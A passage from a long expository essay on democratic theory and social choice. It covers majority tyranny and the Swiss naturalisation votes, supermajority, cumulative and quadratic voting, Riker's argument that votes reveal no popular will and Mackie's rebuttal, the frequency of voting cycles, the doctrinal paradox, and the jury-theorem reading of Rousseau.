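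Several checks support a causal interpretation. The municipalities that changed had shown no unusual trend in the five years beforehand. Applications took three to five years to process, so better-qualified people could not have applied in anticipation of the change. Naturalisations also did not increase through the faster route for people married to Swiss citizens, which a federal office controls.

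The increase was greatest for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, and small or absent for those from southern Europe. It was also large where the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party was strong, and close to zero where the party was weak. These patterns fit the results of *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013), an earlier study of municipalities that used secret ballots. It found that an applicant's country of origin affected the vote more than any other characteristic, including language skills. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

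According to the 2019 study, councils rejected fewer people because councillors had to justify rejections and courts could review their reasons, while voters did not have to explain themselves. Of the 37 municipal secretaries who discussed the causes in interviews, 25 said that the duty to give reasons played a major role. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich, naturalisation rates under councils were higher in years after many rejected applicants had won appeals, but appeals made no clear difference under popular votes.

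Councillors may also have been more tolerant than voters, and nobody could observe their private views directly. But a general difference in tolerance would not easily explain why the increase was largest in the places most hostile to immigration, where voters had the most reason to elect councillors who shared their views.

This is the strongest evidence here that popular votes can harm a minority, but it is not evidence against majority rule as such, since the councils also decided by majority vote. The applicants were not an outvoted minority, because they were not yet citizens and could not vote. The change helped them because the people deciding now had to give reasons and answer to the courts.

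### Are the losers the people harmed?

Waldron, who defends majority decision, would accept that the Swiss applicants had a grievance, but he denies that losing a vote about rights alone makes someone a victim of tyranny. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. Majority tyranny becomes a serious worry when the two groups are the same. If they overlap only partly, the vote may just reflect a disagreement about rights that exists within every group.

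California's Proposition 227 abolished most bilingual education in 1998. It was supported by 67% of white voters, 57% of Asian American voters, 48% of Black voters and 37% of Latino voters, so the people it affected were divided. Proposition 209, which banned affirmative action by the state, was supported by 59% of white voters and opposed by 74% of Black voters and 76% of Latino voters. Most voters in the groups that stood to lose from it were therefore outvoted, though someone who thinks affirmative action unjust would deny that the measure violated anyone's rights.

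Waldron sees that kind of dispute as a reason to let people vote. Verdin (2012), in *Defending the Majoritarian Case Against Judicial Review*, explains that Waldron gives special weight to the right to participate, the "right of rights", because people who agree that everybody has rights still disagree about what those rights are. When judges decide instead, the disagreement remains but fewer people vote on it.

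Waldron's argument is a good answer to someone who calls every defeat tyranny, but a weaker one to a persistent minority, whose members can take part in every decision and still lose every time. He limits the argument to societies with working democratic institutions and a general commitment to rights, and he accepts that widespread prejudice against a minority may put a society outside those limits. His conclusion therefore depends on the kind of evidence that Gamble and the other researchers collected.

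### Supermajorities and shifting majorities

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that requiring more than a simple majority often harms the minorities it seems to protect, because it lets another minority block change. Opponents of civil rights used the filibuster this way in the United States Senate. A rule can give extra protection to some groups, but not to every group against every other.

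One of McGann's examples has eight voters in two groups of three and one group of two. Under majority rule, a proposal needs five votes, so any two groups can pass it together, and the smallest group is as useful a partner as the others. If a proposal needs six votes, the two larger groups must both agree but don't need the smallest, which loses its bargaining power. If it needs seven, the existing law stays unless all three groups want to change it, which benefits whoever wrote that law.

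McGann concludes that simple majority rule best protects the worst-off minority, because that minority needs the fewest allies to overturn a bad result. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, had made a related argument in 1983. He argued that majority cycles have an advantage, although theorists generally regarded them as a defect. If every winning coalition can lose to another, nobody has to lose permanently, so people who lose today have a reason to remain in the system and look for new allies. When Ann and Ben divided $90 between themselves and left Cleo with nothing, for example, Cleo could offer Ann a better deal.

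This protection fails where a minority most needs it. In the town with the fixed 60–40 division, majorities never form a cycle, because the same 60 people rank the options in the same order every time and none of them wants anything the 40 could offer. California was closer to the situation Miller had in mind, because its majorities changed from one proposition to the next. Supermajority rules are easier to justify where a minority already has the legal rights it needs and wants only to keep them, but they do not help people who are still trying to obtain those rights.

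### Cumulative and quadratic voting

Two other proposals change what voters can do with their ballots. The American legal scholar Lani Guinier defended cumulative voting in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994). Under this system, each voter has as many votes as there are seats to fill and may give several or all of them to a single candidate.

Suppose 100 voters with five votes each elect a council of five, and the same 60 always oppose the other 40. If voters can give each candidate at most one vote, the majority's five candidates receive 60 votes each and win every seat. Cumulative voting lets voters give several votes to one candidate, so the 40 can divide their 200 votes equally between two candidates. The majority's 300 votes are not enough to give four candidates 100 each, so the minority wins two seats.

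One objection to cumulative voting is that a minority must coordinate its votes. If the 40 divide theirs equally among four candidates and the majority divides its votes equally among five, the minority's candidates receive 50 votes each, the majority's receive 60 each, and the minority wins no seats. A well-organised minority can avoid this mistake more easily than a scattered one.

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, lets voters directly express how strongly they care about an issue. They spend credits on votes, and the cost is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, people stop buying when the next vote would cost more than it is worth to them. Someone who cares ten times as much about an issue therefore buys about ten times as many votes, provided everyone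 thinks a vote is equally likely to affect the result.

If each of the 51 people who gain 1 from the measure buys one vote, each of the 49 who lose 10 buys ten, and the measure fails by 490 votes to 51. The net vote is −439, the same as the net gain. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used this method to choose priorities among 107 possible bills. Each legislator had 100 tokens to spend, and an equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes.

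If voters pay with money, the rich can afford more votes, so the Colorado legislators and most other users of the method have given everyone the same number of artificial credits. But these credits can show only which issues matter most to each voter, not whether one voter has more at stake than another. If the measure with 51 winners and 49 losers were the only one on the ballot and everyone had 100 credits with no other use, all 100 people would spend all their credits and cast ten votes each, and the measure would pass by 510 to 490.

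## Riker and his critics, 1982–2003: whether a vote expresses a popular will

Cumulative and quadratic voting are attempts to record more of what voters want. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker used the theorems of Arrow and McKelvey, along with cases from American history, to argue that no voting system can reveal the will of the people.

### Riker's argument

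According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, Riker used "populism" to mean two propositions: that government policy ought to follow the will of the people, and that the people are free when their wishes are law. He did not mean the style of politics that sets ordinary people against an elite. Both propositions, which Riker argued against, could come from Rousseau.

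- Several voting rules are fair, and they can choose different winners from the same ballots.
- Majorities can form a cycle, and ordinary ballots usually hide it.
- People who control the agenda can steer the result, and voters can misreport their preferences. Observers cannot tell which results came about in this way.
- The result of a vote therefore has no meaning as the will of the people.

Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes Riker's conclusion that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". Riker still wanted elections, but under what he called liberalism, their more modest purpose is to let voters remove their rulers, and nobody has to treat the winner's programme as the people's command.

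### The Wilmot Proviso

One of Riker's historical cases concerns the war with Mexico. In August 1846, President James Polk asked Congress for $2 million towards acquiring Mexican territory. David Wilmot, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment banning slavery in any land the United States acquired. The House added the ban by 83 to 64 and passed the amended bill by 85 to 80. The session ended before the Senate voted, so Polk did not get the money that year.

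Riker thought that the House's preferences formed a cycle. A simplified version needs only three groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Democrats | Money alone | Nothing | Money with the ban |
| Northern Democrats against extending slavery | Money with the ban | Money alone | Nothing |
| Northern Whigs against the war | Nothing | Money with the ban | Money alone |

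If any two groups make a majority, one majority (the Democrats together) prefers the money alone to nothing, another (the two northern groups) prefers the money with the ban to the money alone, and a third (the southern Democrats and the Whigs) prefers nothing to the money with the ban. Whatever the House did, a majority would have preferred something else. A majority supported the money until Wilmot split that majority by bringing in slavery. Riker called this kind of move heresthetics, the art of winning by changing what a vote is about.

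The political theorist Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), re-examined this case and found that Riker had misread a vote in the congressional record. The totals above already make a cycle doubtful. The money with the ban beat the money alone by 83 to 64 and beat doing nothing by 85 to 80, and three options cannot form a cycle when one beats both of the others. A cycle remains possible if some Whigs voted insincerely for the amended bill, perhaps to embarrass Polk, but that explanation relies on a guess about private preferences that contradicts the recorded votes.

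In a later chapter, *More of Riker's cycles debunked*, Mackie examined the other published cases he could find, beginning with one Riker had detected in the Constitutional Convention of 1787. He concluded that cycles, agenda control and strategic voting are not, in the words of his book's publisher, "sufficiently harmful, frequent, or irremediable" to trouble a theory of democracy. Hinich (2005), reviewing *Democracy Defended*, complained that it interprets social choice theory in an "excessively argumentative" way. Even if Mackie is right about every case, neither the few dozen published examples nor his refutations of them can show how often cycles occur.

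### How often cycles occur

Evidence on how often cycles occur has since improved. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley's summary of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009. They concluded that cycles are possible but probably not widespread. Most of the data came from small or unusual electorates. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) examined 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021.

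Barbaro and Kurella used surveys in which 424,413 people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Someone who gives three parties 8, 6 and 3 points prefers them in that order. Combining the respondents' rankings gives the result of every pairwise contest. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, and among the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the Peruvian respondents to correct for groups that the survey under-represented. Alejandro Toledo beat every rival in 96.7% of the 10,000 samples they drew from the weighted data.

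Cycles lower down the rankings were almost as rare. The elections contained 8,099 sets of three options, and five of these were cyclical. If every ranking had been equally likely, as in Guilbaud's calculation, about 710 would have been cyclical.

The Dutch election of 2017 shows why even close results seldom produce a cycle. Among the 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks. Reversing both of the narrow majorities would create a cycle, but the only ranking that helps to reverse both puts GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 respondents ranked the parties this way, since left-wing voters seldom prefer the conservatives to the centre. Any other strict ranking that helps to reverse one majority strengthens the other. Black's condition of single-peaked preferences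 does not hold exactly in any large electorate, but here it held for about 80% of respondents, which was enough to prevent a cycle.

Ranked ballots also suggest that majority cycles are rare. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections (most of them for public office), 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, and all 328 Australian elections they examined. Fewer than 1% lacked one. In one of the two American exceptions, a 2022 school-board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had switched the two, Hutchinson would have beaten both rivals. In the other, a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, eight such switches would have produced a Condorcet winner.

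Cycles therefore occur in real elections, but rarely. They may be more common elsewhere. Only 74% of the 22,309 online polls that Todd and Volić examined had a Condorcet winner, though some of the others may have had ties rather than cycles. The polls with a winner averaged 33 voters and nine options. More importantly for Riker, surveys about parties do not measure what happens inside a legislature, where members write the options and can combine several issues in a single bill. When Ann, Ben and Cleo divide $90, a cycle is certain, and dividing a budget is a somewhat similar problem.

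Sean Ingham argues in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* that even if Riker's critics are right that majority cycles are rare, this does not answer him. If a law is legitimate because it expresses the people's will, the theory has to define that will for every possible electorate, not only the likely ones. This is a good objection to the view that the vote creates the general will, but it is weaker against the view that a majority is a usually reliable sign of what people want, because a sign can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

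### Rules that disagree

Riker's claim that the winner depends on the rule has better support. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, the Republican Kurt Wright had the most first-choice votes. The city used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. The Progressive Bob Kiss won. The Democrat Andy Montroll would have beaten each of the others one-on-one. Plurality, instant-runoff and pairwise voting, all of which people seriously defend, would thus have picked three different winners from the same ballots. In Alaska's special congressional election of 2022, Nick Begich would have beaten each of his two rivals one-on-one, but the instant-runoff count eliminated him first.

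Disagreements between voting rules are much more common than cycles. In the presidential elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied, the candidate who beat every other candidate head-to-head (the Condorcet winner) also won the most votes only 79% of the time. Rules that use voters' whole rankings disagree less, since 93.4% of the winners under Borda's count were also Condorcet winners.

The results can differ and still be meaningful. A town may have a mean income of $60,000 and a median of $45,000, and both figures describe it accurately. Likewise, Wright's plurality and Montroll's pairwise victories are both facts about what the voters of Burlington wanted. But a populist in Riker's sense needs one will for the government to carry out, so he must explain why one of these facts has more authority than the others. He cannot settle this by appealing to equal treatment of voters, because all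 three rules treat voters alike.

### Manipulation

Riker's most sweeping claim is that manipulated voting results are meaningless, and that honest ones are too, "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* and objects that Riker treats what could happen as though it did.

Researchers can also distinguish the two cases better than Riker allowed. If six drivers who want a limit of 50 km/h vote for 40 to keep out 30, their ballots do not show their real preference, but a survey asking them to rate all three limits probably would. Barbaro and Kurella used ratings instead of votes for this reason. Survey respondents can also be insincere, but they gain little by lying because their answers do not elect anyone.

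Changing the agenda does not always distort the result. Before Wilmot's amendment, northern and southern Democrats could vote for the same bill while expecting opposite things from the new territory. The amendment split their majority by forcing them to vote on a disagreement that already existed. The vote afterwards was therefore better evidence of the House's real opinion.

This argument also applies to Riker's own liberalism. If elections are too arbitrary to show what voters want, they can't show that voters want a ruler gone. Riker could answer that officials will behave better if they might lose office, whatever the vote means. But the threat restrains them only if bad conduct makes defeat more likely. That requires the result to depend on what voters think of the officials, which is part of what Riker denied.

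### Votes as judgements

Another reply is that votes can express judgements about what the group ought to do, rather than preferences. The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn proposed this in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), as did the philosopher Joshua Cohen in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986). According to Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (2015), Cohen had commented on Coleman's paper and was working on Rousseau at the time.

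In Cohen's version, the standard of the common good does not depend on the result of the vote. Citizens vote to express their beliefs about what would meet that standard, and they revise those beliefs in light of what others think, so the count is part of the evidence. Cohen granted that Riker might be right about what he called a "purely procedural account of the general will", on which the will is whatever the procedure produces.

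On the epistemic account, a cycle shows that a vote has failed to identify the best option, though one may still exist. If three doctors' rankings of treatments form a cycle, nobody concludes that the patient has no best treatment. Condorcet took much the same view of cycles. Arrow's theorem still applies to rankings of judgements, because it concerns the form of rankings, whatever their source. But its independence condition loses much of its appeal, because it forbids using voters' opinions of C to decide between A and B, even though those opinions may be evidence of which is better.

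Cohen's reply answers the charge that the idea of a common good is incoherent, but it does not show that voters are good at finding it. That depends on how accurate their judgements of the common good are, and on whether they vote on those judgements at all. The reply also changes what a majority vote reveals. If the majority is correct, we learn what is good for the people, but otherwise we learn only what most of them believe is good for them. Rousseau thought that the people always will their own good, so for him discovering what was good for them was discovering their will. Without that premise, voters could correctly identify the common good even though hardly any of them want it.

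### Three judges

Judgements also raise their own problem, because people usually have reasons for them, and majorities can contradict themselves about those reasons. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, sets out the standard example, which the American legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager published in 1993. Three judges hear a plaintiff's claim that a defendant broke a contract. The law awards damages if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it.

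| Judge | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant breach it? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Each judge applies the law correctly, yet the plaintiff wins if the court votes on the two issues and then applies the law, and loses if it votes directly on damages. Daunou's syllogism has the same structure.

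Kornhauser and Sager called the conflict between the two methods the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit thought the problem arose in any group that votes on connected propositions, not only in courts, and in 2001 he restated it as the discursive dilemma. In his version, the propositions the majority accepts, including the law itself, cannot all be true together.

Christian List and Pettit then proved, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. They considered groups that judge at least two propositions and their conjunction, such as "valid", "breached" and "valid and breached". They asked for a rule with these properties:

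- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgements.
- The group accepts either each proposition or its negation, and never contradicts itself.
- Swapping the members' judgements among them makes no difference to the result.
- The group's answer on each proposition depends only on the members' answers to it, and in the same way for every proposition. List and Pettit called this systematicity.

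No rule has all four, as the example of the three judges shows. Because the members are interchangeable and the rule treats all propositions alike, only the number of votes for a proposition can matter. If two votes out of three are enough, the court finds that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it and that he owes no damages, which is inconsistent. If two votes are not enough, the court rejects "valid" and must accept "not valid", which has only one vote. One vote is therefore enough for any proposition, including "the defendant owes damages", so the court awards damages for breach of a contract that it considers invalid.

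Larger courts can have this problem too. If four judges on a court of nine accept both issues, one accepts only validity, one accepts only breach and three accept neither, then validity and breach each win by five votes to four, but damages lose by five to four. The same argument applies with five votes in place of two.

Mongin questions systematicity because a court may have good reason to treat a point of law differently from a verdict. Later theorems allow different rules for different propositions and require only that the group decide each proposition by the votes on it. For many sets of connected propositions, and under some further conditions, the only rules that meet this requirement give all the power to one person or a small group. Guilbaud had derived a similar result, with a dictator, in 1952, but List and Pettit did not know his work.

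### Reasons or conclusions

A group that wants to remain consistent has to decide whether to vote on the reasons or on the conclusion. If it votes on the reasons and deduces the conclusion, it can defend its position. The court can tell the defendant that he must pay because he had a valid contract and broke it, even though two of its three judges think he should pay nothing.

Voting on the conclusion respects that majority but leaves the court unable to explain its verdict. It cannot say that the contract was invalid, since most of its members think it was valid, and it cannot say that there was no breach. This matters to the plaintiff, who may want to appeal, and to later courts. Mongin describes a fourth judge who must make the best of what the first three decided. If a similar contract comes before her, she will want to know whether such contracts are valid, and she cannot learn that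 from a verdict given without reasons.

Voting on the reasons seems better for a body that must justify its decisions, as the Swiss councils had to, but somebody must decide which propositions count as reasons, and that person gains some of the power Riker attributed to people who control an agenda. Members can also gain by voting strategically. For example, Judge A believes that the contract was valid but that the defendant owes nothing. If she votes that the contract was invalid, validity fails by two votes to one and the defendant pays nothing, which is the outcome she thinks right.

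The same difficulty can arise in an electorate, where nobody chooses between the methods. Suppose that 90 citizens vote separately on keeping taxes where they are, running more buses, and balancing the budget, and that the town cannot do all three. Thirty want current taxes and more buses and accept a deficit, 30 want current taxes and a balanced budget without more buses, and 30 want more buses and a balanced budget and accept higher taxes. Each citizen's plan is workable. But each proposal passes by 60 votes to 30, a net vote of 30, so the government must go against a majority whichever proposal it drops.

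### One question with two answers

The case that a majority vote reveals a popular will is strongest when the vote is on a single isolated question with two contradictory answers. With only two options, there can be no cycle, and voters have no reason to misreport which result they want. Majority rule is also the only rule that meets May's conditions, so Riker's objection that different fair rules can produce different results no longer applies. The discursive dilemma cannot arise either, as long as the majority does not have to give reasons for its decision.

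A referendum on whether to abolish the death penalty comes close. If 55% vote to abolish it and nobody has deceived or intimidated them, it is reasonable to say that most voters want it gone, even if some think it cruel, others fear executing the innocent, and others object to the cost. But the country must still punish its murderers somehow, and the vote does not produce a majority for life imprisonment, thirty years, or any other sentence.

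## From 1988: whether errors and private interests cancel in large electorates

Even in a referendum with two options, some people guess, some are misinformed, and some vote for their own advantage. A statistical version of the cancelling argument implies that this hardly matters in a large electorate. If errors and private interests push about as many voters one way as the other, they offset each other, and whatever the voters have in common decides the result.

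Suppose 10,000 people vote on a yes/no question that has a correct answer. One in ten knows it, and the other 9,000 toss coins. The coin tossers divide almost equally, and about 96% of the time the margin between their yes and no votes is below 200. The 1,000 informed voters all choose the correct answer, so it wins practically every time. In an electorate 100 times as large, the informed voters' margin would be 100 times as large, but the coin tossers' typical margin would be only ten times as large, because the typical margin among random votes grows with the square root of their number.

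Private interests can cancel in the same way. Suppose 1,001 farmers, like Rousseau's earlier, vote on a drain that benefits each of them by 2. The drain also affects each farmer privately, and this effect is equally likely to fall anywhere from a loss of 10 to a gain of 10, independent of the others'. A farmer votes no only if he privately loses more than 2, so each has a 60% chance of voting yes, and the drain almost certainly passes. The result follows the farmers' common interest even though each votes selfishly.

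A larger electorate does not help if most voters privately lose more than the common benefit is worth to them. As in the village of five, they can defeat the drain even when the private effects sum to zero, and adding farmers with the same mix of interests only increases the margin.

### Rousseau through the jury theorem

Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, used Condorcet's jury theorem to interpret Rousseau. On their reading, he held that there is a common good, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that the assembly's vote is the most reliable guide to it when citizens try to identify it and vote accordingly. Condorcet's model rests on the same assumptions. It also gives a reason for Rousseau's hostility to factions, since people who vote as a block contribute fewer independent judgements.

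The next year, in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989), the philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron criticized this reading, and Grofman and Feld replied. All four agreed that Rousseau's voters give their opinions on a matter of fact. Estlund corrected a suggestion that Rousseau might have learned of Condorcet's ideas through their mutual friend d'Alembert. Rousseau published *The Social Contract* in 1762, three years before d'Alembert and Condorcet became associated, so any influence probably ran from Rousseau to Condorcet.

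*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) rejects the premise that all four shared. It defends a constitutive account, in which the vote determines what the general will is. On this account, there is no separate fact for the majority to be right or wrong about, so a theorem about accuracy cannot explain why the minority is mistaken. Rousseau's admission that a people does not always see its own good counts against this reading. Even if the reading is correct, the theorem still applies to questions whose answers do not depend on the vote, such as whether a new bridge will reduce traffic.

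Waldron's more damaging objection was that the theorem makes large majorities reliable only if voters are right more than half of the time, and he doubted that Rousseau believed this of ordinary citizens. Voters who know nothing should still be right half of the time by chance, and Condorcet attributed lower accuracy to prejudice. Condorcet also thought that a very large assembly could not consist of very enlightened people. Enlarging an assembly can therefore make it less reliable. If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If the assembly grows to 1,001 and average accuracy falls to 51%, the majority is right only about 74% of the time.

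Condorcet suggested that unenlightened people should vote directly only on matters such as security, liberty and property, which they understand well enough through their own interests. On other matters, they should elect representatives more enlightened than themselves. Rousseau, who rejected representation, relied on an exceptional lawgiver to guide a people. Waldron thought debate among citizens was a more promising remedy, provided it did not destroy the independence of their votes.

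### Argument, copying and deference

Grofman and Feld originally described voters as reaching their choices "without any group deliberation". Waldron objected that the theorem does not require this. Votes stop being independent when one person votes yes because another does, but not when one person persuades another with an argument. The theorem uses each voter's accuracy at the moment of voting, however the voter acquired it. Estlund likewise thought the danger was deference, not communication. Grofman and Feld accepted that independent voters may talk to one another, but found only limited evidence that discussion makes groups more accurate than counting votes alone.

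Waldron's defence succeeds for any single question, but it makes the voters' accuracy harder to know. People who hear the same arguments tend to be right or wrong about the same questions. Suppose 1,001 voters are each right 65% of the time on half of the questions they face and 45% of the time on the other half. Their votes on any one question are independent, and each voter is right 55% of the time overall. Yet the majority is almost always right on the first half of the questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about half of the time, less often than a single voter.

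This kind of dependence is easy to miss. Any two of these voters are both right on 31.25% of the questions, compared with 30.25% if their errors were unrelated across all questions. That difference of one percentage point is enough to remove the advantage of having 1,001 voters.

Deference can also help, because some people know more than others. Cancelling one vote against one is the best use of the evidence only if voters are equally accurate. Grofman and Feld's reply relies on a theorem that the most accurate way to weight independent votes is to give each voter a weight of ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)), where *v* is that voter's probability of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one vote of the first kind cancels more than five of the second. In a group with three voters of the first kind and six of the second,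 simple majority rule is right 91% of the time and the weighted rule 97%.

The same weights show when an expert should defer to a majority. If one member of a group is right 90% of the time and the other eight are each right 60% of the time, she should change her mind only if at least seven of the eight disagree with her. Grofman and Feld put the number at six, but the formula gives seven. To use these weights, a group must already know which members are more accurate, and people who disagree about a policy often also disagree about who is more accurate.

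### What factions do to the count

Suppose again that 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, and that they split into three nearly equal factions. How much damage the factions do depends on whether each one copies a single leader or decides its common position by a vote among its members.

| How the 1,001 voters decide | Probability that the result is right |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes independently | 99.9% |
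| Three blocs, each following its own internal majority | 99.7% |
| Three blocs, each following one leader | 57.5% |
| One bloc with more than half of the voters, following one leader | 55% |

If leaders decide how the three blocs vote, the blocs amount to three voters, and the other 998 people contribute nothing. If each bloc holds an internal vote, nearly all of the information is preserved, as Estlund suspected it might be. Grofman and Feld replied with smaller cases. When nine equally accurate voters vote first within three groups of three and then between the groups, accuracy falls by at most about two percentage points. A majority faction does more harm. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the full group of nine is right 73% of the time, but a faction of five that imposes its decision on the rest is right only 68% of the time. In the worst case, a clique of three controls the five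 and a pair controls the three, which leaves the whole group no more accurate than one person.

These calculations assume that factions want to find the common good, but Estlund argued that Rousseau's main complaint was that members of a faction ask what is good for the faction. They are voting on a different question, so adding their votes to everyone else's does not pool knowledge about the common good. He also suggested that Rousseau's pluses and minuses might be small biases towards private interest, which cancel when many people lean in different directions but not when only a few factions are left. Estlund's reading fits Rousseau's text better than the arithmetic alone, because Rousseau wrote that a faction's will is general for its members but particular for the state.

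In *Factions in Rousseau's du contrat social and federal representation*, Bovens and Beisbart (2007) call the jury-theorem reading tempting but inconsistent with crucial parts of the text. They connect Rousseau's worry about factions with federal assemblies in which each country casts a single block vote. Many such assemblies give small countries more weight than their populations warrant, but still less than large countries.

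Suppose three countries have 60%, 25% and 15% of a federation's population. If their block votes are weighted in the same proportions, the largest country decides everything, and someone in a smaller country can never affect the result. This is Rousseau's case of one faction that outnumbers all the others. With weights of 8, 5 and 4, any two countries can outvote the third. This gives everyone some influence, but the two smaller countries can then overrule 60% of the people. The example doesn't assume that there is a correct answer or that voters are accurate, so Rousseau could have had good reason to oppose factions even if voting does not discover anything.

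### Opinions that cancel and opinions that lean

Grofman and Feld also described how preferences can cancel. If one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, their rankings offset each other in every pairwise comparison. In data on four possible presidential candidates in 1980, the preferences left after cancelling fitted a single left–right scale from Edward Kennedy through Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford to Ronald Reagan. Majority votes between the candidates could therefore produce a consistent ranking, even if some individual voters did not place the candidates on that scale. But consistency does not show that the ranking was right or that the voters were well informed.

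In *The Rational Public* (1992), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that the random errors of poorly informed individuals also cancel, leaving a meaningful collective opinion. Many people give a different answer when a pollster asks them the same question again, yet the percentages for the whole public usually change little. Among 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once, 58% showed no significant change. This stability is good evidence that poll results are not mostly noise, but weaker evidence that the public is right, because an error that most people share also produces stable percentages.

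Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, tested the argument with policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American National Election Studies. He used the survey data to simulate what the public would think if everyone were fully informed. In such simulations, a researcher estimates how opinions vary with political knowledge among people of similar backgrounds, predicts each respondent's opinion at a high level of knowledge, and adds up the predictions. Althaus found significant distortions in the original results, which made the public appear more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than it would have if everyone were equally well informed.

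One cause was that some social groups knew more about politics than others. Suppose 40 landlords would benefit from policy A and 60 tenants from policy B. Four-fifths of the landlords know which policy is better for them, but only two-fifths of the tenants do, and everyone else guesses.

| Group | Informed votes | Guesses for A | Guesses for B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
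| 40 landlords | 32 for A | 4 | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| 60 tenants | 24 for B | 18 | 18 | 18 | 42 |
| All 100 | | 22 | 22 | 54 | 46 |

The guesses cancel exactly, but policy A still wins by 54 votes to 46, even though 60 people would prefer B if they understood it. A's margin is just the number of informed landlords minus the number of informed tenants. Random errors are therefore harmless only if they are about equally common on both sides.

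Simulated opinion is not the same as real informed opinion, because the method assumes that people who know little would come to agree with better-informed people of similar backgrounds. But people who follow politics closely may also differ in their values or party loyalties, and learning more facts would not remove those differences. Still, a great advantage of Althaus's comparison is that nobody has to know which policy is correct.

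### Economists as a benchmark

The economist Bryan Caplan went further by comparing public opinion with what he considered the right answers. His 2006 Cato Unbound essay, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, set out the method of his 2007 book of the same title. He used a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates answered the same questions about the economy. Where the two groups disagreed, he presumed that the economists were probably right.

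The groups' answers differed significantly, at the 1% level, on 34 of 37 questions. Ordinary Americans were more sceptical of markets and foreign trade, more worried about losing jobs to new technology, and more pessimistic about the economy. If these views are mistaken, the errors do not cancel, because they run in the same direction. An informed minority could decide the outcome if the majority voted at random, but it is outvoted when the majority shares an error.

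Statistical significance does not show how large the differences were, because with samples of this size a gap of about nine percentage points on a yes/no question would be significant. Caplan gave a better indication of size in a later exchange with critics, writing that economists and the public differ much more than the public's far left and far right do.

The economists might be the biased group, since they earn more than most people and may lean towards free markets for ideological reasons. Caplan therefore adjusted the comparison for both self-serving and ideological bias. Large differences remained, so wealth or ordinary party politics is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The adjustment does not rule out errors that come from economists' shared training. The 250 economists read similar textbooks and learned similar models, so their judgments are not independent, and the problem of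 correlated errors applies to the benchmark as well as the public.

In *Ideology and dystopia* (2008), Jon Elster and Hélène Landemore accused Caplan of "pro-market and pro-expert biases". They also rejected his explanation that voters are "rationally irrational", holding comforting beliefs because a single vote is too unlikely to matter for their mistakes to harm them. *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), part of Cato Unbound's debate on Caplan's essay, offers the simpler explanation that even an open-minded person cannot respond to economic arguments he has never heard. The blog post *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* argues for the term "correlated errors" if the cause is mainly ignorance.

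Whether voters' errors come from ignorance or irrationality affects the remedy, since teaching can help people who lack information but may not help people who enjoy their mistakes. It does not affect cancelling, because errors in the same direction add up in either case. *No-Bullshit Democracy* places Caplan's book in a libertarian literature that prefers markets or rule by cognitive elites to democracy. His survey does not show that either alternative would govern better, because it measures beliefs and does not compare institutions.

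### When voters do not know who gains

Majorities can also fail when voters are neither prejudiced nor careless. *The Perverse Politics of Polarization* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2023) models an election in which voters do not know who will gain from a policy and who will lose, and some may know more than others. Voters then become wary of a policy because other people support it. A majority may vote against its own preferences and information, even if each voter thinks it unlikely that anyone else is better informed.

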